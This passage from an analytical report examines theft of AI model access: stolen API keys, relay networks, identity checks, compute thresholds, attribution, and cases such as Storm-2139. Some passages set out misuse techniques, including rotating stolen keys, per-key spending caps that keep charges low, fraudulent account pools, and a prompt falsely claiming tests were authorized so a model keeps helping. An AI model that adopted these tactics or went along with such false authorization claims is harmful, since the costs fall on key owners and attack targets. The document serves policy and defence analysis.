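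Someone who steals a key never signs up, so even a perfect sign-up check would not catch them, and the verified identity on the account belongs to the victim. Two indictments for illicit mining describe the same problem with whole accounts. In one, the Department of Justice accuses two Iranian nationals of using a company's account to order at least five servers in its name. The company learned of the servers from a bill of more than $760,000. In the other, the Department of Justice's *Northern Minnesota Man Indicted for “Cryptojacking” Scheme* accuses Joshua Armbrust of mining on the accounts of Digital River, a payments company and genuine customer, starting ten months after he resigned from it.

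Verified contact details still have some use here. A provider that sees strange requests on a key can call the owner, if it has a number that the thief has not changed. For large orders, it could require approval from a second person at the customer. Requests on ordinary model keys have no equivalent step, because each one is small and the provider answers it at once.

**Relay.** The outcome depends on how the relay gets its supply. A relay on stolen keys is simply the previous case repeated many times. One that opens its own accounts has to pass sign-up each time, and there identity checks can hurt it badly. The relay that Sysdig measured in early 2025 would have needed about 48 new accounts a day to run on $100 promotional credits. If each identity document could verify only one account every 90 days, the operator would need

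48 × 90 = 4,320 documents

to keep going. A verified identity that cost more than $15 would have been enough to make Poison Claude unprofitable. The check has to count how often somebody reuses a document, though, or it will weaken as GitLab's payment card check did.

The 2024 proposal's rules for resellers would catch few relays. A reseller under contract with a cloud company can be told to check its customers, but a relay operator presents itself as an ordinary customer. The provider has to infer from the traffic that many people are using the account. Even then, it knows only the operator, not the people who wrote the requests.

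### A theft of Parks's size, in training operations

Compute governance depends on thresholds, so it matters whether a thief could reach them. Chip-hours convert to operations as follows:

(money / hourly price) × 3,600 seconds × operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. A real training run gets less than the maximum, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. At $3 an hour, $3.5 million of stolen computing would provide

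$3,500,000 / $3 ≈ 1.17 million processor-hours, and

1.17 million × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations.

Cloud companies have charged roughly $2 to $10 an hour for an H100 in recent years, so the table uses prices of $2, $3 and $10. It compares the results with two legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced models, applies above 10^26, the figure Executive Order 14110 also used.

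| Price per hour | Processor-hours | Operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1,750,000 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| $3 | 1,170,000 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% | 1.7% |
| $10 | 350,000 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5% | 0.5% |

At $3 an hour, a thief would need about six thefts of Parks's size to reach the European threshold and about 60 to reach California's, if all the computing went to a single model. Newer processors perform more operations per dollar. If they performed three times as many, a theft of Parks's size at the $2 price would reach about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, still below both thresholds, so a reporting rule set at either level would not have detected his theft.

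The November 2026 rule sets its threshold by how much computing power a data centre provides at one time, not the total over a training run. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

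At $3 per processor per hour, Parks's theft spread evenly over eight months would equal about 200 processors running nonstop, a quarter of the threshold. Ho's theft of $5.2 million in computing from AWS over three months would equal about 785, slightly above the threshold. In both cases the customer on record was an American, so the provider would have had no reason to count the computing as Chinese use, whoever was behind it.

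Using a model takes much less computing than training one. The 1.17 million processor-hours would keep a server with eight H100s running for nearly 17 years, and such a server can run a capable open-weight model. Thefts like these are a more realistic route to unmonitored use of existing models than to a secret frontier model. Lowering the thresholds far enough to catch such thefts would also cover many ordinary customers, which Egan and Heim wanted to avoid.

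### The case for and against KYC

The best argument for KYC is that it slows repeat abuse. A thief who can replace a suspended account within a day loses almost nothing when caught. If each new account needs a different verified person, the cost of getting in (*a* in the thief's sum) rises with every suspension. KYC works best against schemes that earn little per account, such as mining on free accounts or reselling promotional credits.

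KYC also leaves evidence, which could raise *r*, the expected punishment. Its usefulness depends on how careful the thief is. Parks used companies and bank accounts in his own name, so verified records would mostly have confirmed what investigators could find anyway. In Ho's case, records in Merrill's name would have pointed to a victim, and police traced Ho through a reused user ID.

The proposed two-year retention period may also be too short. Parks's fraud ended in August 2021, so the period would have expired about eight months before his arrest. Providers could then have deleted the records unless investigators had already requested them.

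Critics doubt that know-your-customer rules would catch serious criminals. ITIF, a think tank, supported the proposal's aim, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) concluded that the proposal's flaws would make it ineffective. Others had told the department that malicious users were savvy enough to avoid verification. The four cases support this criticism where thieves use stolen keys, but not where they need a steady supply of new accounts.

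The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. Much of the gap comes from uncertainty about how many companies it would cover. The low estimate assumes 25 cloud companies, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not sell cloud computing. Neither figure includes the time honest customers would spend proving who they are, or the sales lost when some of them gave up.

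Honest customers would also give up some privacy. A provider that stores names, addresses and payment details for millions of people holds the kind of data that Ho received in exchange for his forged licences. Thieves could steal it and use it to pass another provider's checks. A provider could reduce this risk by keeping proof that it had verified a customer and deleting the identity documents, but it would then have less to give the police.

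The last objection also applies to stricter rules on free access, because people who can't pass the checks, including buyers barred by region, would have more reason to pay for stolen verified accounts. Part of the loss would then move to honest customers. Cloud companies absorbed the bills that Ho and Parks left unpaid, but the bill for a stolen key goes first to the customer who passed the identity check.

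## Investigations of misuse through stolen access: who was really using the model

The owner of a stolen key gets the bill, and the provider's records list the owner as the customer behind everything the thief asked the model to do. If the thief used the model to break into a company or to make sexual images of a real person, an investigator who starts from those records will first reach the owner.

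Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists this cover as one of three things criminals gain from a stolen credential, along with free computing and something to resell. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and the companies that supply their software, entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched from key to key, which mixed the requests with the owners' ordinary traffic. The campaign targeted 42 organizations and got into at least 14.

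A commercial relay makes the records even harder to interpret. It may spread one customer's requests across many victims' keys and send many customers' requests through the same key. The provider can see which account was charged, which server sent the request and often what the request was, but not who typed it.

Sometimes another company is between the user and the model's developer. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a relay network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person and believed that Kimi was doing the work. Because the requests came through fraudulent accounts, the account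 records pointed to the wrong person, probably in the wrong country.

### Wallets and keys

Researchers who studied illicit mining rarely learned the thieves' names either, but they could tell which thefts belonged together. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil grouped malware into campaigns partly by the wallets where the thieves received the coins. A stolen key instead identifies the customer who gets billed, so if one relay uses 40 stolen keys, the provider's billing records show 40 unrelated customers.

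To link thefts of model access to each other, an investigator has to find something the thief reuses, such as the server that sends the requests, the instructions built into a hacking tool or a list of targets. These are weaker links than a cryptojacker's wallet. A cryptojacker could change wallets too, but the coins always had to go to an address the cryptojacker controlled, whereas a relay operator can move to a new server without losing any income.

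Researchers could also check claims about wallets, because the mining pools' payment records were public. With stolen model access, only the provider has the logs, so outsiders have to take its attributions largely on trust. Anthropic's accounts are detailed and specific, but it competes with the Chinese companies it accuses.

Investigators used to take skilful work as a sign that a government or a well-funded group was behind an attack. Anthropic no longer considers skill a reliable sign, because one person working alone can now get it from a model.

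### Storm-2139

The best-documented attempt to identify the people behind stolen model access is Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images through its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), they made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities.

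The users requested images with a simple program that worked through a relay, which also saved each finished image on a rented server. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users.

The announcement says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources. But the complaint says Microsoft does not know exactly how the thieves got all the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades stolen data.

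Microsoft says the fraudulent use lasted at least 53 days, from July 26 to September 17, 2024. It thinks the abuse would have gone on longer if it had not cancelled and replaced the customers' keys. Microsoft discovered the abuse in late July, so the thieves apparently continued for about seven weeks after that. They may have switched to new keys as the old ones stopped working, but Microsoft does not explain the delay in its complaint.

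In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let the company seize a website the group depended on, and the filings became public in January 2025. Members of the group discussed the lawsuit on channels Microsoft was watching, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four people.

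| Name and alias | Where Microsoft thinks they live | What Microsoft alleges they had |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia, "Fiz" | Iran | The image program's website and code, and stolen keys |
| Alan Krysiak, "Drago" | United Kingdom | Relay addresses, stolen credentials and a relay for Azure and other AI services |
| Ricky Yuen, "cg-dot" | Hong Kong | A version of the relay for Google's cloud, and what seem to be stolen Google keys |
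| Phát Phùng Tấn, "Asakuri" | Vietnam | Relay addresses, stolen credentials and a relay for Azure and other AI services |

Microsoft has published only part of the evidence for these names. For Fiz, it showed a message-board post claiming that Fiz had leaked a first name in code posted online, followed by a link to a LinkedIn profile with that name. For Drago, it showed an email sent to a lawyer on January 11, 2025, saying that Drago was using and selling Azure access. Another email listed Asakuri among the people involved in selling Azure keys and described a relay with more than 3,500 users. Yuen's version of the relay was in a public code collection under the alias cg-dot.

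This is stronger evidence that the aliases belonged to the service than that Microsoft matched them to the right legal names. Members who feared a lawsuit had a reason to accuse others, and a first name and a LinkedIn profile could fit the wrong person. Microsoft probably has more evidence. In the complaint, it credits its investigation and "discovery", the legal process for demanding records from others in a lawsuit, but does not say which companies supplied records or what they contained.

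The published clues to the names all came from what the group wrote in public and from members turning on one another after the seizure, not from the accounts that were billed. Claims Journal reports that Microsoft used this infighting to identify some of the members. The lawsuit was therefore a way to investigate the group as well as to stop the service.

Microsoft identified two more people, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, whom it linked to the relay software, but kept the right to sue again. It was also preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad. As of early December 2026, no later ruling appears to be public, so the allegations against the four remain unproven.

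Seven alleged users are still anonymous in the complaint. Microsoft says four of them made harmful images. The other three, who seem to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. Like the Russian student whom Sysdig found, they suggest that people who use stolen access do not always use it to make harmful content.

### Hacking at the key owner's expense

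In 2026 investigators found attack tools designed to run on stolen AI access. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes what the security company Bitsight found when it followed 16 criminal forums from February to August. One seller advertised a program that searches for weaknesses on its own. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. The seller provides no model, so the owners of the keys pay for the scans.

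Owners often discover a theft through the bill, so a buyer could use the spending limit to keep the charges on each key low and avoid notice. Bitsight does not say that buyers do this.

Bitsight saw the offer but has not confirmed that the program works. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. Bitsight argues that the program would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. But the count comes from an advertisement, and a scanner's "finding" can be anything from a serious flaw to an outdated setting.

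Customers of such tools may not know whose model they are using either. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a toolkit sold as a purpose-built criminal AI. Google found that the toolkit ran on public models, including its own Gemini, and that criminals were stealing API keys to support this kind of activity.

Sysdig's *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes someone who used an exposed server rather than a stolen key. The server ran Ollama, a program for hosting open-weight models, and anyone on the internet could use it without a password. On June 12 and 14, 2026, this person connected it to a program that looked for weaknesses in a target, chose among known flaws and tried to break in, with the model making the decisions. The four sessions lasted about 15 hours in total.

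All the targets were on private networks, and they included practice applications that the person had apparently set up. Clark says the person's intention is unclear and the tool might have a legitimate use. The program's instructions to the model included a statement that the tests were authorized, which Clark interprets as a way to keep the model cooperative. The evidence therefore shows that the person used the server without authorization to develop a hacking tool, but it does not show an attack on an outside victim.

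Zenity Labs, which also recorded intruders on decoy servers, did see an attempted attack on a real target, which its sensors blocked before it was complete. Zenity thought a person was probably directing the model, because the intruder repeatedly told it to try again. Google said in September 2026 that it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic described operations from the same year that ran for hours or days with little supervision, though people still chose the targets. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as fully autonomous.

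### Models inside the victim's cloud

Open-weight models let an intruder avoid the model companies. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes an intruder installing such a model inside cloud accounts they had already broken into. Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group with alleged links to China that has targeted medical, academic and military research in North America.

Google's wording leaves room for doubt about who did it. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google "suspects" the group, but Gizmodo reports that the group "has been observed" running an open model in its targets' clouds, which makes the attribution sound settled. Google's suspicion is plausible because the group is interested in AI and, by Google's account, has been researching how to run open models locally.

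With no model provider involved, the only outside record is the cloud company's, which shows graphics processors in use but under the victim's account. Somebody has to notice the extra use and find the model on the rented machine, where the prompts survive only if the intruder's software kept them. Ticong notes that research institutions already use a lot of computing, which makes an extra model easier to overlook. The same group had stayed in some research networks undetected for more than a year.

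Investigators have to rely on the usual traces of a break-in, as they do with a hidden miner. But they lack the one advantage of a mining case, a payment that could lead to a wallet, because an intruder who uses the model's answers receives none.

### What requests, timing and payments can reveal

When a provider or a decoy records the requests, investigators may learn far more about the person using the model than they could about a miner, because requests often describe that person's plans, tools and targets.

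Clark's case is the clearest example. The hacking program sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could reconstruct each stage of the program and watch its developer rewrite parts during the day. The sessions came from four internet addresses, but the same program, the same practice targets and home internet connections in India linked them to one person. The program also requested three commercial models that the server did not have, which suggests its operator had built it for paid services and switched to the free server.

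A thief who already has an account may be even easier to trace. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into an AI company's test system and stole its keys. The criminal's work then switched automatically from their own keys to the stolen ones. A provider that sees the same project stop on one key and continue on another can connect the two, even if the accounts are under different names. Another criminal used stolen access to continue developing an online shop for stolen payment cards, which linked the key theft to a second business.

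A regular timing pattern can also link stolen keys, even when the provider never reads the requests. The two stolen keys that Wiz followed received small test calls about a minute apart, which pointed to one operator.

Payment records could identify the relay operators. Most of the unofficial services that Zhang and colleagues studied accepted Chinese payment apps, and the companies that run these apps normally know who owns an account. Investigators would need those companies' records, which may be hard to get from another country, and some relays accept cryptocurrency. Microsoft has published no payment records in the Storm-2139 case, so tracing operators this way is still mostly a possibility.

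A relay's records may expose its customers. Microsoft says the Storm-2139 relay logged the text of users' requests, so anyone who seizes such a server could learn what its customers had asked for.

A provider's records may not last, however. Microsoft keeps prompts and answers on the Azure OpenAI Service for up to 30 days, and approved customers can turn that storage off. In Permiso's experiment on Amazon's cloud, 42 days passed between the first abuse and the block. Under a 30-day limit, the prompts from the first 12 days would have been gone. By contrast, a wallet's payment history at a mining pool could remain available for years.

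Requests can also mislead investigators, because a thief can claim to be an authorized tester and a relay's traffic may combine the plans of people who have never met. Investigators who search a stolen key's traffic may also read the owner's confidential work. Still, they probably have better evidence on a single theft of model access than on a typical mining theft, if somebody catches it early.

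### Bans that hit the wrong customer

Providers usually respond to misuse by closing the account. This hinders a fraudster who owns the account, but if the account belongs to a theft victim, it cuts off a paying customer while the thief switches to another stolen key.

Microsoft's stated procedure reduces the risk. When its staff confirm abuse, they email the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. For the owner of a stolen key, this email may be the first sign of the theft. But the procedure makes an exception for severe or recurring abuse, which a thief running an illicit image service on the key may produce. Cancelling the key and issuing a new one is usually better than closing the account, because it stops the thief without cutting off the owner. Microsoft did this for the customers in the Storm-2139 case.

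Relay networks of fake accounts create the opposite problem, since their operators can afford to lose accounts. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. At its peak, the operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. Moonshot's ten-day operation averaged fewer than six requests per account per day:

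300,000 / (5,380 × 10) ≈ 5.6.

An ordinary customer could easily send that many, so a provider that judges each account separately has little evidence to judge by. Anthropic instead tries to trace a whole network to one organization, and can ask suspicious accounts to verify their identity. Tracing works only if the network serves one organization. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing all the traffic to Alibaba would have been wrong.

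### Misleading statistics

Researchers and governments judge who is adopting AI from data on its use by country and industry. Relays distort this data. A Danish user of the Storm-2139 service would have appeared in account records as an American company. If Anthropic had gone by the accounts' apparent locations, it would have counted most of Moonshot's traffic as use in Singapore and Japan.

The effect is largest in small countries. Moonshot's relay carried about 30,000 requests a day. If all of them had appeared to come from a country whose real users sent 50,000 a day, measured use there would have been 60% too high, compared with 0.6% in a country whose users sent 5 million. These country totals are invented, but they illustrate why a high figure for a small country near a region without legal access is worth checking.

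Counts of misuse have the same weakness, because one hacktivist with many keys can look like many compromised customers, and one relay account can serve thousands of users. The model companies' counts also leave out misuse of open-weight models, and Bitsight found that mentions of those models on criminal forums had risen sharply. If more criminals switch to them, recorded misuse at the big providers could fall even as total misuse rises.

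### Who is responsible for the harm?

When a thief misuses a stolen key, the key's owner, the relay's operator and the provider can each blame the others. Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for controlling who uses its products and for any use that breaks the terms. This responsibility concerns the customer's "End Users", and a thief would not normally count as one, though a literal reading might cover a stolen key. In its lawsuit, Microsoft treated the customers as victims and accused the thieves of draining customers' funds and interfering with their contracts. A court could still find an owner careless for leaving a key in public code. That would matter most to somebody outside the contract, such as a person shown in a fake image or a company attacked with the stolen access.

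The legal case is strongest against a relay operator who knowingly sells stolen access. Microsoft sued under computer crime, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, the last of which can triple the damages. The case is less clear against someone who only wrote free relay software, because legitimate companies use such software too. An operator who buys access from dozens of suppliers might also say that it did not know which keys were stolen.

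The provider, unlike the key's owner, can compare requests across all its customers. Microsoft says in its defence that it had content filters and monitoring, and that the group deliberately worked around them. A person shown in one of the images could reply that the abuse continued for about seven weeks after Microsoft found it. The lawsuit would not settle that argument even if Microsoft won, because neither the key owners nor the people in the images are parties to it.

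When an exposed server or a hijacked cloud account runs an open-weight model, no model company handles the requests, so more of the responsibility falls on the owner. Clark notes that an owner who has left a model server open is probably not watching it. Such an owner would see heavier use of the machine, as would the owner of a computer hijacked for mining, but nothing to suggest that a stranger was using it to practise break-ins.
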